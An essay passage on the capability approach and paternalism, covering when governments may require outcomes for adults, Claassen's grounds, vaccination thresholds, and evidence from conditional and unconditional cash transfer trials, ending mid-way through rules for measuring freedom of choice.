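People often make choices that close off other options, without anyone thinking that the government should intervene. A man who spends his twenties training as a dancer is unlikely to become a surgeon, and parents can't undo having had a child. If a government blocked every choice that made a person's Q₂ smaller, she would not be allowed to use the many options she had.

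Sterilisation is hard to reconcile with the view that irreversibility is enough to justify a ban. It alters the body, is often permanent, and closes an option that most people regard as central. Yet a woman of forty with three children who asks for the operation is exercising the reproductive choice that Nussbaum's list protects. Stopping her would deny her that choice to preserve her option of having more children, which she has decided against.

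A mistake does more harm if the person can't reverse it. Suppose 100 people choose some procedure and five of them later regret it. If they can undo it after a year, they live with a total of five years of regret. If they can't, and each has 50 years to live, the total is 250. A compulsory six-month wait would add 50 years of delay across the whole group, but if it led three of the five to change their minds, it would prevent 150 years of regret. On these figures, the wait is worthwhile.

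A permanent ban is much harder to justify, because going without something for life is irreversible too. The other 95 people would lose 95 × 50, or 4,750 years, of something they would have gone on wanting. To outweigh that, a year of regret would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a year of going without. Nussbaum would not decide by adding up years across people, since she wants each person above the threshold. Regret is also an unreliable measure, because a woman who can't undo a procedure may come to accept it. Still, on this calculation, irreversibility alone seems to support waiting periods and good information more than bans.

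The severity of the loss can change that balance. A tattoo and Type III cutting are both hard to reverse, but only the cutting is likely to damage a woman's health, her sex life and her safety in childbirth. One plausible measure of severity is how many central capabilities the act would push below the threshold, and how far. Slavery would affect nearly all of them, whereas a healthy person who gives up a kidney may lose little. This test gives a government some reason to forbid the most destructive acts even to people who want them. Begon, who would let a consenting adult have a healthy limb removed, would reject it.

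The severity of a loss can't justify every intervention either. Death closes more options than any operation, yet a man with gangrene is still allowed to refuse surgery. If only the loss of options mattered, forced amputation would be easier to defend than a ban on cutting. Most people find the ban easier to defend, which suggests that they give great weight to whether the government itself has to violate someone's body.

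Doubt about consent affects how a ban can be justified. If a woman agrees to cutting only because her family has threatened to disown her, stopping it protects her from other people without overriding her free choice, so the ban has the same justification as a law against assault. But evidence of pressure in a community does not show that every woman in it was pressured. Where officials can find out what each woman wants, perhaps through a private interview and a waiting period, they have less reason to forbid the procedure to everybody. If women would not feel safe answering honestly, a general ban may be the only protection that works, though it would also stop women who freely chose the procedure.

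A refusal can also result from pressure. An elderly patient may turn down an operation because her children are worried about the bill. Her doctor should speak to her without them and make sure she knows about any help with the cost. If she understands her condition and still refuses, the surgeons must not operate.

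## Other cases where an adult's outcome may be required

Surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, but some other rules seem to require particular outcomes for adults who could choose for themselves. Most governments fine drivers who don't wear a seat belt, tax income and forbid employers to put workers at unguarded machines. Nussbaum accepted many such rules in *Women and Human Development* (2000), but was much more reluctant to do so by the time she wrote *Creating Capabilities* (2011).

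### Nussbaum's exceptions in 2000

In the earlier book, Nussbaum held that some capabilities matter so much that a government may sometimes promote the functioning itself, even for adults. She named health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. Her example for health was health and safety rules. Affiliation includes showing concern for other people, so she thought a government could make citizens pay taxes and obey the law. She also did not rule out compulsory voting.

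A second group of exceptions concerned adults who, without being coerced, "want to sign away a major capability in a permanent way". She defended laws on helmets, seat belts and drugs in such cases. A motorcyclist who suffers a severe brain injury may lose the ability to work, plan his life and keep his friends. She extended the argument to losses that need not be permanent, and accepted that governments may restrict dangerous medicines and discourage smoking and drinking.

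Several of these rules have a simpler justification. Begon observes that we make people clean up spills at work because somebody else could slip, but we don't make them do so at home. She also doubts that people who pay tax because the law compels them are showing concern for anyone. A better reason to tax them is that other people's capabilities depend on clinics, courts and schools, which cost money. Laws on seat belts, helmets and drugs are harder cases because they usually restrict the same person they are meant to protect.

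### The exception she kept in 2011

By 2011, Nussbaum rejected policies that make adults live healthily, but she kept one exception, that government must treat people with respect whether or not they choose it. She imagines that the United States gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back to "purchase" respectful treatment. Officials humiliate anyone who keeps the penny. Everyone can afford to pay, so everyone has the option of respect. Nussbaum still finds the scheme unacceptable, because her whole list of capabilities is based on the ideas of dignity and respect.

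This exception restricts officials, who may not treat a citizen with contempt even if she agrees to it. In that respect it is stricter than the law of assault, under which her consent can make an act lawful. It requires very little of the citizen herself, who may still join a comedy club whose members insult her or spend her life apologising to everyone she meets.

The two books conflict directly on health. An official who wanted to make overweight adults exercise could find some support in the 2000 text but none in the 2011 one. The books are much closer on seat belts. In the later book, Nussbaum calls "reasonable safety regulation" plausible unless it takes away a freedom that human dignity requires, and driving without a belt is hardly such a freedom. She complains, though, that political compromises on drugs don't always make sense, since alcohol was legal while marijuana mostly was not.

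The same seat-belt law could therefore be acceptable under either book. In the 2000 book, the importance of the capability is a reason to pass the law, whereas the theory in the 2011 book only permits a parliament to do so. Safety regulation is still hard to distinguish from healthy-lifestyle policy. A helmet takes seconds to put on and doesn't prevent the ride, while a compulsory diet would affect every meal, but that is a difference of degree.

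### Claassen's five grounds

Claassen studied Nussbaum's exceptions and derived from them five grounds on which a capability theory may have to promote functionings.

An adult's outcome may also be required when the person has no capacity for voluntary choice. A man with advanced dementia may go hungry with food in front of him, so his carers have to make sure he eats. According to *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, all capability theorists agree that functionings should be the target for people in this position. Nussbaum describes the goal a little differently. She wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, with a surrogate exercising some of these for them if necessary, and even voting on their behalf. Both views require carers to make sure the man eats, but they could conflict if he had always opposed a certain treatment. A surrogate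 might refuse it for him, while a carer whose target was his health would insist on it.

Capabilities may also need training, in adults as well as in children. A stroke patient who skips her walking exercises may never recover the ability to walk.

A functioning in one area of life can support capabilities in others. Nussbaum defends play and leisure partly on this ground, citing women who do a paid job and then all the housework and care. This burden makes it harder for them to take part in politics, stay healthy and keep friends. A government could use the same reasoning to cap working hours, so that people rest even if they would rather do overtime.

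A fourth ground for requiring an outcome is to prevent people from giving up a capability. This problem arises with slavery contracts, some irreversible operations, and driving without a seat belt. The law makes a driver wear a seat belt so that she does not lose most of her other options in a crash.

Finally, some capabilities depend on a shared practice and disappear, even for people who want to use them, if too many others stop taking part. A language is of little use to someone when no one else speaks it, and voting is a poor way for a few citizens to govern themselves when most ignore the election. Requiring someone to take part for other people's sake counts as paternalism under Claassen's broader definition, though not in the usual sense.

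Compulsory voting illustrates the argument from participation. Suppose a town has 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer citizens, and 80 percent of the richer group vote but only 40 percent of the poorer group. The poorer group casts 400 of the 1,200 votes, or a third. If compulsion raised turnout to 90 percent in both groups, the poorer group would cast half the votes, and politicians would have more reason to listen to it. Supporters of compulsory voting add that people who don't vote benefit from a democratic system that others maintain.

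When voting is compulsory but the ballot is secret, officials can check only that a citizen turned up. She loses an hour and the option of staying at home, but she can still support nobody by leaving her paper blank. Compulsory turnout is therefore easier to defend than a duty to back a candidate. It is still a bad remedy for low turnout among the poorer half of a town if they vote less because the polling station is two bus rides away.

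### How exceptions could become the rule

Claassen doubts that the exceptions will stay exceptional, because training, support and participation are relevant to so much of life.

People forget languages they don't speak and lose strength they don't use, so a government that had to keep every adult above the threshold in every capability would have a reason to make them keep practising all their lives.

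Requirements justified by their support for other capabilities can spread even faster, since one functioning may affect many capabilities. With ten central capabilities, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways in which a functioning from one area could support a capability in another. One strong link from each area would give a government an argument for requiring functionings in all ten. Health has especially many links, because illness can interfere with work, friendship, politics and play. An official could therefore defend compulsory exercise, the policy Nussbaum rejected in 2011, as protection for all of these without claiming that health matters more than choice.

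The case for requiring participation would also apply widely, because so many valuable activities depend on other people taking part. A village choir may have to close if its tenors leave, but few people would want the council to force tenors to sing.

The other two grounds look narrower, since most adults can choose for themselves and few give up a capability in a single act. But stopping people from giving up a capability also becomes a broad ground once it covers temporary losses and small risks. Nussbaum's list in 2000 included both slavery and cigarettes.

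The expansion is limited because none of these links is enough to justify compulsion. If exercise supports a woman's capacity to work, then she needs some exercise. But whether anyone should order her to exercise depends on how much she needs, whether she would get it anyway, and what she would lose by being ordered.

### When choosing itself depends on functionings

The health economist Afschin Gandjour argued in 2008 that some functionings are prerequisites for capability as well as results of it. As *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* summarises the point, policy must promote mental health and education as achievements, not merely as freedoms, to protect people's capacity to choose.

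Capability can depend on functionings directly or indirectly. A patient who has never learned to read can't compare two treatments from their leaflets, which directly limits his choices. Indirectly, functioning well in other parts of life can protect people from mental disorders and negative thoughts, which constrain freedom. A severely depressed woman with three job offers might be unable to see any of them as possible for her. Gandjour concludes that everyone should have an initial endowment of physical and mental health, education and other functionings that affect capability.

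This raises a difficulty for a policy of only offering help. If the woman is too ill to weigh her options, she can't weigh treatment either, and she may need to recover somewhat before she can decide whether to be treated. In the most severe cases, her situation is close to that of someone who can't make voluntary choices at all.

But Gandjour's argument supports only as much health and education as a person needs in order to choose. A smoker with a mild cough can understand the risks and compare his alternatives, so he already has enough. Most people could also receive an initial endowment in childhood. It doesn't follow that a government may make adults maintain it for the rest of their lives.

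### Three checks and a choice of means

Claassen thinks three features of a capability theory determine whether it can limit the exceptions: how high its thresholds are, how many capabilities it lists, and how far it holds people responsible for losing capabilities through their own choices.

A lower threshold leaves less to enforce. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 50 can't read a medicine label and 400 couldn't pass a secondary-school examination. A government committed to the first standard would have 50 people to worry about instead of 400. A shorter list also helps. Halving the list from ten capabilities to five would cut the number of possible links between them from 90 to 20.

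Responsibility matters because a duty to repair a loss is also a reason to prevent it. If a government owes injured motorcyclists lifelong care, however they were hurt, it has a strong reason to make all motorcyclists wear helmets. That reason is weaker if the government owes less to those who knowingly took the risk.

All three checks have drawbacks. People between the old threshold and the new one may get no help, and a list without play would do nothing for women exhausted by housework after a day's paid work. Few people would leave the motorcyclist lying in the road, and Nussbaum could hardly accept that, because she wants every citizen above the threshold. A government could treat him and charge riders who go without helmets a higher insurance premium. It could also set one threshold for what it offers and a lower one for what it requires. The town could then teach all 400 adults who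 wanted to reach examination standard, and consider compulsion only for the 50 who can't read a label.

Governments can also choose among several means, which Claassen arranges from information to coercion. In between are free services, default appointments that people may cancel, payments, conditions on benefits, and fines. Information and free services add to what a person can do. A default leaves her options much as they were if cancelling is easy, and Nussbaum accepts nudges of this kind. A fine makes refusal more expensive and burdens the poor most, since 1,000 rupees might be an hour's pay for one person and a week's pay for another.

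### Questions for an official

An official who is considering a requirement could ask these questions in order, so that she looks for ways to add options before she thinks about removing any:

1. Can the person actually take up the option? If not, provide it first.
2. If she declines it, is she able to decide for herself? If not, who should decide for her?
3. Whose capabilities would the requirement protect, hers or other people's?
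4. Do those capabilities really depend on this functioning, and how much of it is enough?
5. Would information, a better offer or a default secure that much?
6. If only a requirement would, can officials enforce it without pushing anyone below the threshold in some other capability?

If a requirement would protect only the person herself, the official should normally accept her competent refusal. To override it, the official would need to show that she risks a loss as grave as the motorcyclist's brain injury, and that the requirement would burden her about as little as wearing a helmet.

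### Adult literacy classes

Suppose that 1,000 adults in a district can't read, and that 150 of them enrol in a free evening class in the main town. The other 850 have not necessarily declined. If the course takes 300 hours, a labourer who could have earned 20 rupees an hour loses 6,000 rupees by attending. Some women may be unable to travel after dark. Suppose an official then moves the classes into the villages, pays people for their time and provides childcare, and enrolment rises to 600. Another 80 need glasses or a different kind of teaching. The remaining 320 can attend but choose not to.

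Two of Claassen's grounds seem to favour compelling adults who cannot read to attend literacy classes, because nobody learns to read without practice, and reading helps with medicines, contracts and jobs. But a pharmacist can explain a dose, and ballot papers can carry party symbols. A woman of seventy who manages in these ways may gain little from 300 hours in a classroom, which is far more than a helmet law requires. Other people's capabilities hardly depend on her attendance either, because her grandchildren can learn to read at school. The official should keep the class open to her without making her attend.

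The case for a requirement is stronger for a man of thirty who is living on unemployment benefit. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* suggests that a government with relatively generous welfare rights may induce, and perhaps even force, people to acquire the functionings they need to take part fairly, such as literacy and a language that doesn't shut them out of work. This is an argument about what he owes to the people who support him, so it does not depend on reading being good for him.

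It applies only if he could learn, and Robeyns concedes that it may be very hard to tell people who could but don't from people who can't. The official should also consider what happens to the claimant if he refuses. He could live with losing a tenth of his benefit, but losing all of it might leave him without food. In that case he would have no real opportunity to refuse, and the condition would amount to compulsion.

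### Vaccination

A parent with easy access to a vaccine may still be unable to protect her child from measles if too few other families vaccinate. Some babies are too young for the vaccine, and it fails in a small share of recipients. The safety of both groups depends on how widely the disease can spread.

A simple model shows how many people have to be immune. Let R be the number of people whom one case would infect, on average, if nobody were immune, and let p be the share of the population who are. One case then infects R × (1 − p) people, and an outbreak dies out if that number is below 1. This gives

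p > 1 − 1/R

Suppose R is 15, a typical figure for measles. At least 14 in every 15 people, or 93.3 percent, must be immune. If the vaccine works in 97 percent of those who get it, and nobody is immune from an earlier infection, about 96.2 percent of the population must be vaccinated.

In a town of 10,000, that means vaccinating 9,622 people, so 378 can go without. If 100 can't have the vaccine for medical reasons or because they are too young, up to 278 others can refuse. Suppose 9,000 people are already vaccinated, 650 have not been able to get to a clinic and 250 refuse. A mobile clinic that vaccinates all 650 brings the total to 9,650, which is enough without compelling anyone.

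Suppose instead that 300 people lack access and 600 refuse. The mobile clinic brings the total only to 9,300, which is 322 short. The official should then try better information and default appointments. If these don't close the gap, she has a reason to require vaccination without claiming to know what is best for the people who refuse it. She also needs to know where those people live, because the model assumes that everyone mixes evenly. If most of them live in one neighbourhood, an outbreak could spread there even though the town as a whole has reached 96.2 percent.

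Tetanus calls for a different policy because people don't catch it from one another. A gardener who refuses the vaccine endangers only himself, and he would be no safer if all his neighbours were vaccinated. The official should offer a competent adult the vaccine free, explain the risk and accept his decision.

Even for measles, bodily integrity rules out holding an adult down to inject her. A government could instead fine people who refuse vaccination, or keep unvaccinated staff away from newborns and patients with weak immune systems. A nurse who objected would lose her place on the ward, so the hospital should first try to find her a post elsewhere.

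## Designing an intervention that adds options

An official who wants more girls to finish school can pay families whose daughters attend, remove whatever keeps girls away, or give families money to use as they choose. None of these relies on a law that compels attendance. They differ in what a girl or her parents must do to get help, and in what the family loses if she stays home.

### What a refusal costs

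Suppose a girl can go to school or stay at home, and the government offers her family 10 dollars a month. If the money depends on attendance, the family can choose between school with 10 dollars and home with nothing. If the money is unconditional, they can choose between school with 10 dollars and home with 10 dollars. The unconditional offer is at least as good for them whatever they prefer, because they still get 10 dollars if she goes to school and now also get it if she stays at home.

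A new conditional transfer adds an option for a family that had no support before, and takes nothing away. But if families already receive 10 dollars a month and the government starts to require school attendance, they lose the option of keeping the money while a daughter stays at home.

This reasoning treats the family as a single person. If a father wants his daughter at home and she wants to go to school, unconditional money may not get her there, whereas money that depends on her attendance gives him a reason to let her go. A government that doesn't pay families who refuse the condition can also help more of the others with the same budget.

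The table compares five offers from programmes in Malawi, Morocco and the Indian state of Bihar.

| Offer | What the family must do | What it loses if the child stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cash, Malawi | Daughter attends at least 80% of school days each month | The next month's payment of 5 to 15 dollars, and payment of any secondary-school fees |
| Unconditional cash, Malawi | Collect the money | Nothing |
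| Conditional cash, Morocco | Register at the school; child misses no more than four days a month | That month's payment of about 8 to 13 dollars |
| Labelled cash, Morocco | Register at the school | Nothing, once registered |
| Bicycle money, Bihar | Daughter enrols in grade 9 | The money for the bicycle |

### Cash with and without a condition in Malawi

Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011), in *Cash or Condition?*, ran the first randomised trial to compare conditional cash, unconditional cash and no cash. It covered 2,284 girls and young women in Zomba, a poor district in southern Malawi, who were aged 13 to 22, had never married and were in school at the start. The researchers randomised whole areas, and 506 girls got a conditional offer, 283 got an unconditional one and 1,495 got nothing. Through 2008 and 2009, parents received between 4 and 10 dollars a month and the girls between 1 and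 5. The average total of 10 dollars a month was nearly a tenth of what a typical Malawian household consumed.

Staff checked the attendance of every girl in the conditional group each month. If she had missed more than a fifth of school days, the family got nothing the following month, but payments resumed once her attendance recovered. Girls in the unconditional group only had to turn up and collect the money. Most seem to have understood this, since only one of the fifteen whom the team later interviewed had feared losing her payments if she stopped going to school. But they also knew about the conditional scheme and thought the programme was there to support girls' education, so the trial did not test cash without any message about school.

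Both kinds of transfer reduced dropout, but unconditional cash was only 43 percent as effective. Among enrolled girls, those in the conditional group attended over ten more days in 2009 than those who got no transfer. The conditional group also scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an English reading test. The unconditional group showed no clear improvement in attendance or test scores.

Unconditional transfers, however, reduced marriage and pregnancy more than conditional ones did. By early 2010, 18 percent of the girls without a transfer had married. The share was 7.9 percentage points lower in the unconditional group but only 1.2 points lower in the conditional group, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. About a quarter of the girls without a transfer had been pregnant. Unconditional cash lowered that share by 6.7 points, while conditional cash made little difference.

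### What happened to girls who failed the condition

In Zomba, the conditional transfer kept more girls in school than the unconditional one but didn't prevent more marriages, even though hardly any girl was both married and in school. This was because many girls left school under either scheme, and only the unconditional one kept paying them after they left.

Based on teachers' reports from early 2010, roughly 61 of every 100 girls would be in school with unconditional cash. Another 8 would be there only if the money depended on attendance, and 31 would have left either way. In the conditional group, 69 were in school, and about one of them had married. About half of the 31 who had left were married, for 16 or 17 marriages in all. In the unconditional group, 39 had left school, but only about a quarter of them had married, for 10 or 11 marriages in all.

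Baird and colleagues' adjusted estimate is that the condition lowered the dropout rate by 5.8 percentage points. About half of the girls who left school married, so that would prevent roughly three marriages per 100 girls, too few for a trial of this size to detect. Comparing only the dropouts is not quite fair because the transfers affected who dropped out, but comparing marriage rates between the whole groups avoids this problem.

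Girls who failed the condition were not worse off than girls who had never received an offer, and they married at about the same rate. But they lost the money just when it might have most helped them put off marriage. Poverty plausibly matters here, since about a quarter of the young women who were sexually active before the programme said they had started the relationship because they needed the man's help or wanted gifts or money.

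An official aiming at capabilities and one aiming at functionings would disagree about the 8 girls who would attend only under the condition. With unconditional cash, these girls had the money and evidently a school they could reach, but they stayed away. If they made that decision themselves, the condition meant they would lose money by refusing an option they already had. If a parent decided, the condition may have given the girls an option they lacked. Baird and colleagues found no evidence that girls and parents disagreed about schooling, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, though a frightened girl might not have reported a disagreement.

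The case for requiring school attendance is much stronger for a thirteen-year-old than for a woman of twenty, and the trial included both. The condition raised enrolment at all ages, but it improved English only among girls under sixteen. Unconditional cash was better than conditional cash at preventing marriage and pregnancy, and the difference was much larger among those sixteen or over. A programme could therefore attach a condition for younger girls and drop it as they approach adulthood, which would also roughly fit with respecting their growing judgement.

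The condition made it cheaper to raise enrolment. In the conditional group, the smallest offer, 5 dollars a month, raised enrolment as much as larger ones did. Without a condition, the programme would have had to pay parents more than 10 dollars to get the same result. The condition is clearly the better buy if the target is enrolment. But if the programme aims to expand what a girl can do with the next few years of her life, it also has to count the money that girls lose when the government stops paying those who drop out.

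### After the payments stopped

*When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) reports on interviews with the same young women in 2012, more than two years after the last payment. The gains from unconditional cash had mostly gone. Marriages and pregnancies among the women who received it had jumped within months of the programme's end, and by 2012 these women were as likely as the others to have married or had a child. An earlier large reduction in HIV infections had also disappeared.

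The women in the unconditional group had married about half a year later on average. This delay has some value, particularly to a girl who would otherwise have married at fifteen, but she could wait only while the programme paid her. These women also scored lower on an index of empowerment, which included self-esteem and aspirations, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested.

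The lasting gains were among young women who had already left school when the programme began. The researchers offered conditional cash to all of those in the treatment areas, and many went back to school. By 2012 they had completed about 0.6 more years of school than similar women without a transfer. The share who had ever married was 10.7 percentage points lower, and they had fewer children. None of them were offered unconditional cash, so nobody can tell how many would have returned to school with it.

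Even these women earned no more, and they were no healthier or more empowered. Zomba had very few formal jobs for women, so a woman could learn more from an extra year of school without getting much more choice of work. People designing an education programme in such a place may need to include employers, or at least be modest about what schooling will do.

Baird and colleagues argue that a temporary programme has lasting effects only if it leaves people with more of some asset, such as skills, health or livestock. Small monthly payments tend to go on food and other daily needs. A larger grant might do better. *The Dynamic Effects of Cash Transfers to Agricultural Households* (Aggarwal, Aker and colleagues, 2024) found sustained improvements in food security after large unconditional transfers in Liberia and Malawi. But a large grant does not guarantee lasting gains. In Uganda, young people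 who had received business grants were earning about the same after nine years as those who had not.

The children of women in the unconditional group may have kept some of the benefit. Those born during the programme were about half a standard deviation taller for their age in 2012, after adjustments for which women had children and when. The transfers also affected both, so the finding is only suggestive, but it points to another drawback of the condition, which in practice stopped payments to most girls who left school to have a baby.

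### A label in place of a condition

Morocco's Ministry of Education tried something between the two Malawian schemes. Its programme, Tayssir, paid families in poor rural areas between 60 and 100 dirhams a month (about 8 to 13 dollars) for each child aged 6 to 15. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015), in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, evaluated it across 320 groups of primary schools. Some communities got conditional payments, which a family lost for any month in which the child missed school more than four times. Others got a "labelled" transfer, which schools advertised with flyers that said "So that your child's seat is not left empty". These parents had to register the child with the headmaster, but they kept the money even if the child later stopped attending.

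In communities without the programme, 74 percent of children were attending school after two years. The labelled transfer, when paid to fathers, raised this by 7.4 percentage points. The conditional version raised attendance by about 2 points less. An extra year of education cost about 89 dollars in transfers and 10 dollars in administration, according to Benhassine and colleagues.

Few parents in the conditional communities knew there was a condition, so it can't have been much of an incentive. At the end of the second year, most of them thought the payments were fixed, probably because enrolled children rarely missed enough school to lose any money. The trial therefore doesn't show that conditions are useless. It also can't separate the effect of the label from that of the money, because no group received cash without a label.

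The label seems to have worked partly by changing parents' beliefs. They came to expect more from education, apparently because they took the government's interest as a sign that it was worthwhile. That message may well have been true, and giving parents information respects their choice. But parents also came to think better of the local school, although the programme had done nothing to improve it. A family that sends a child to school because it wrongly believes the teaching has improved does not understand its options any better. An official who uses a label should be able to defend its message, and ideally should improve the school as well.

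### A bicycle to a distant school

Neither money nor a label alone makes a distant school easier to reach. Secondary schools in Bihar are far apart, and many girls used to drop out before secondary school, so the state government gave every girl who enrolled in grade 9 enough cash to buy a bicycle.

A girl who lives six kilometres from school needs 72 minutes to walk there at five kilometres an hour, or 30 minutes to cycle at twelve kilometres an hour. Cycling both ways saves her 84 minutes a day, or 280 hours over a school year of 200 days. The quicker journey may also be safer.

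Girls' enrolment rose by over 30 percent in the first year, according to work by Karthik Muralidharan and Nishith Prakash cited in Ideas for India's *Wheels of power*. To separate the scheme's effect from other changes, the two economists compared girls with boys, and Bihar with neighbouring Jharkhand. Most of the increase came from villages far from a secondary school, as one would expect if distance had been the obstacle. If girls had enrolled just to get the cash, those living near a school should have responded as well.

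The scheme required a girl to enrol to get the money, but the bicycle also made that condition easier to meet, whereas a cash reward for attendance leaves the journey as long as before. She could also use the bicycle for other journeys, such as trips to a market or a clinic.

A bicycle is of little use to a girl whose neighbours won't tolerate her riding it. Giving bicycles to a whole year group may help, because a custom is harder to enforce against hundreds of girls than against one. Ideas for India describes a girl on a cycle as a sign of new norms and aspirations, and argues that enrolment figures alone understate what the scheme did. If so, the scheme may have widened the options of women who never received a bicycle, which an individual cash transfer is less likely to do.

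### Matching the help to the obstacle

Officials can easily offer an option without the means to use it. In Morocco, children dropped out mainly because the school was too far away, the family lacked money, or the child didn't like school. Tayssir greatly reduced dropout among children who disliked school and probably reduced dropout due to lack of money, but it did nothing for those who left because of the distance. A family 15 kilometres from the nearest classroom could register, collect the payments and still have no practical way to send the child.

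Distance can also limit how much a bicycle helps. A trial in Zambia gave bicycles to girls who lived at least three kilometres from school. In *Wheels of Change*, Fiala, Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that attendance improved and dropout fell, and that these benefits generally grew with distance up to a point and then shrank. The girls who live farthest away may need a bus, boarding accommodation or a nearer school.

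Help can also fail to reach people who have difficulty collecting it, such as a mother with a baby and no transport. A round trip to pick up a Tayssir payment cost about 20 dirhams, or 8 percent of the average transfer. The programme sent a mobile cashier to areas without a post office and let families' payments build up so they could make fewer trips.

The obvious remedy is to find out why people don't already do the thing in question before choosing a design. If 40 of 100 absent girls live too far away, 35 can't pay the fees and 25 would rather work, bicycles alone will help at most 40 of them. Some of those 40 will also need help with fees.

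### Conditions that turn away the people in most need

A condition does most harm when it excludes the people the programme was designed to help. In Moroccan communities without Tayssir, 15 percent of children who had already dropped out were back in school after two years. The labelled transfer to fathers raised this to 27 percent, but the conditional one only to about 21 percent. Girls accounted for most of the gap. Labelled payments to fathers raised the share of girls who returned by 11 percentage points, while conditional ones had almost no effect.

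Benhassine and colleagues suggest that adults may not have enrolled these children because they expected them to fail the attendance condition, although the children who did enrol attended well. Headmasters could have made that judgement even if parents never understood the rule. In that case, the condition would have excluded children at enrolment, before anyone recorded their absences.

This doesn't always happen. In Malawi, many young women who had left school returned when offered conditional payments. A trial in Burkina Faso by Richard Akresh and colleagues found that conditional payments did more than unconditional ones for girls and for children out of school. Perhaps it depends on whether a family thinks it can meet the condition. Conditions are riskiest where illness, hunger or seasonal work makes attendance hard to guarantee. In Malawi, the first school term falls when food is scarcest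 and malaria is at its peak, so a sick girl could lose her family's payment in the month they most needed it.

Means tests can exclude people in the same way. In Indonesia, a standard method that estimates poverty from household characteristics missed 53 percent of poor households. Morocco avoided this problem by offering small payments to everyone in its poorest communities, although this meant giving some money to families who were less poor.

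Baird and colleagues propose combining unconditional and conditional transfers, with a basic payment for every adolescent girl and a further payment for those who attend school. Suppose a programme covers 100 girls, of whom 70 attend. A monthly payment of 10 dollars per girl costs 700 dollars if it is conditional on attendance and 1,000 if it is unconditional. A basic payment of 5 dollars plus 5 more for attendance costs 850, and a girl who leaves school keeps half her payment.

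Nobody in the Malawian trial received this combination, so its effects are uncertain. The 5-dollar conditional payment worked on families who would otherwise have got nothing, and it might motivate them less if they already had a basic payment. A basic payment of 5 dollars may also be too small to delay marriage, since the smallest unconditional offers in Malawi didn't delay it. Each extra dollar a month to the parents lowered the share of girls who married by 1.7 percentage points. The combination still looks like the best starting point for a new trial, because it keeps an incentive to attend school while still paying girls who can't.

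### When someone else can refuse for her

Putting a woman's name on a payment does not give her control of it. In half the Moroccan communities, mothers were supposed to receive the payments. About a third of these mothers usually collected the money alone, compared with 70 percent of fathers in the other communities. Others went with their husband or another household member. Paying mothers instead of fathers made almost no difference to schooling. Both parents may have wanted the same thing, or the mothers may have had too little say for the name on the payment to matter.

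The fall in marriage in Malawi raises a similar question. Families there may marry a daughter early because they are poor, so extra money could have removed the parents' reason to do it while leaving the decision with them. A girl who stays single because her father no longer needs to marry her off is probably better off, but she has not gained the power to refuse. The trial does not show whether the girls gained that power. More money for the parents clearly reduced marriage. More money for the girls had an effect of about the same size, but it could have been due to chance.

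The same payment could work against her. In Bangladesh, where the bride's family pays a dowry, unconditional cash might help parents afford the wedding sooner. Baird and colleagues mention a Bangladeshi programme that offered cooking oil to girls aged 15 to 17 on condition that they stayed unmarried. That condition would penalise an adult for marrying, but when parents are arranging a match for a girl of fifteen, it may be the only offer that gives them a reason to wait.

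Designers should therefore ask who can stop a woman from using an option, and plan for that person. Sometimes changing the terms is enough to end the family's objections, as in the Kolkata experiment, where women could work at home. In other cases she may need a payment that her relatives can't collect, or help that they don't know about. Secret help can put her in danger if they find out, so she should have a say in whether it is kept secret.

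### Success judged only by take-up

By the end of its second year, Tayssir had registered about 97 percent of the families in the household survey, and the rate was nearly the same for every version. A ministry that looked only at registrations would have judged the versions equally good and missed that the conditional payments mostly failed to bring back girls who had dropped out.

Counting enrolments is better, but the result depends on who reports them. When Baird and colleagues asked the Malawian girls, unconditional cash appeared to keep more of them in school than conditional cash did. Teachers' reports showed the opposite. The rankings differed because some groups of girls overstated their enrolment more than others. According to attendance registers, 17 percent of the girls without a transfer who said they were enrolled in one term of 2009 had not attended at all. Girls in the unconditional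 group exaggerated just as often, but those in the conditional group, whose attendance was checked by staff, did so much less.

A programme can also meet its goals and still have unintended effects. In Zambia, the girls with bicycles were still attending school more and dropping out less up to four years later. Girls from schools where parents had to pay a small sum towards the bicycle expressed a stronger wish to delay marriage and pregnancy. But *Empowerment Paradox?* (Garcia-Hernandez, Prakash and Steinert, 2025), which examined the programme after five years, found higher rates of early marriage and teenage pregnancy among girls who had been offered bicycles. The same girls reported more empowerment and less violence from partners and relatives.

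An official who had promised to reduce early marriage would have to call that a failure, while one who had promised to raise attendance could call it a success. Someone who cares about options would need to know how old the girls were, whether they chose their husbands, and whether they could have stayed in school. A nineteen-year-old who can travel by herself and marries a man she likes has used her freedom. If a fifteen-year-old leaves school because she is pregnant and the school won't take her back, she has lost most of the options the bicycle gave her.

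## Measuring whether a person's options have grown

If a village gets a secondary school and nothing else changes, a girl who lives there can do everything she could before and can also go to the school. Her new capability set contains her old one, so almost everyone would agree that her options have grown. Most changes add some options and remove others. If her family moves from a farm to a city, she may gain the chance to become a teacher but lose the chance to farm. Neither capability set contains the other, so an evaluator needs a rule for comparing them.

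Economists have proposed several rules for judging whether a person's options have grown. They all assume that the evaluator knows what the person could do, but in practice the evaluator may have only survey answers. The rules are easiest to understand if each option is a single occupation, though each option in a real capability set is a combination of functionings.

### Valuing the best option

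Economists usually value a set of options by its best member, so by their measure a commuter who prefers the bus loses nothing when she can no longer cycle or walk. This fits badly with Nussbaum's view that societies should promote opportunities, which people may or may not use.

Suppose a woman likes farming best, then weaving, then teaching. Under the best-option rule, being able only to farm is as good for her as being able to choose among all three occupations.

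Sen (1987) argues in *Freedom of Choice* that how much freedom a person has is a separate question from how much it contributes to their well-being, and from how much weight a government should give it in its decisions. Someone could defend the rule by saying that losing weaving and teaching does her no harm, since she would never choose them, and still admit that she is less free.

### Counting the options

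At the other extreme, an evaluator could simply count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting follows from three plausible assumptions, or axioms:

1. **Anonymity.** Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom. A woman who can only farm is as free as one who can only teach, because neither has a choice.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
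3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change which set offers more freedom.

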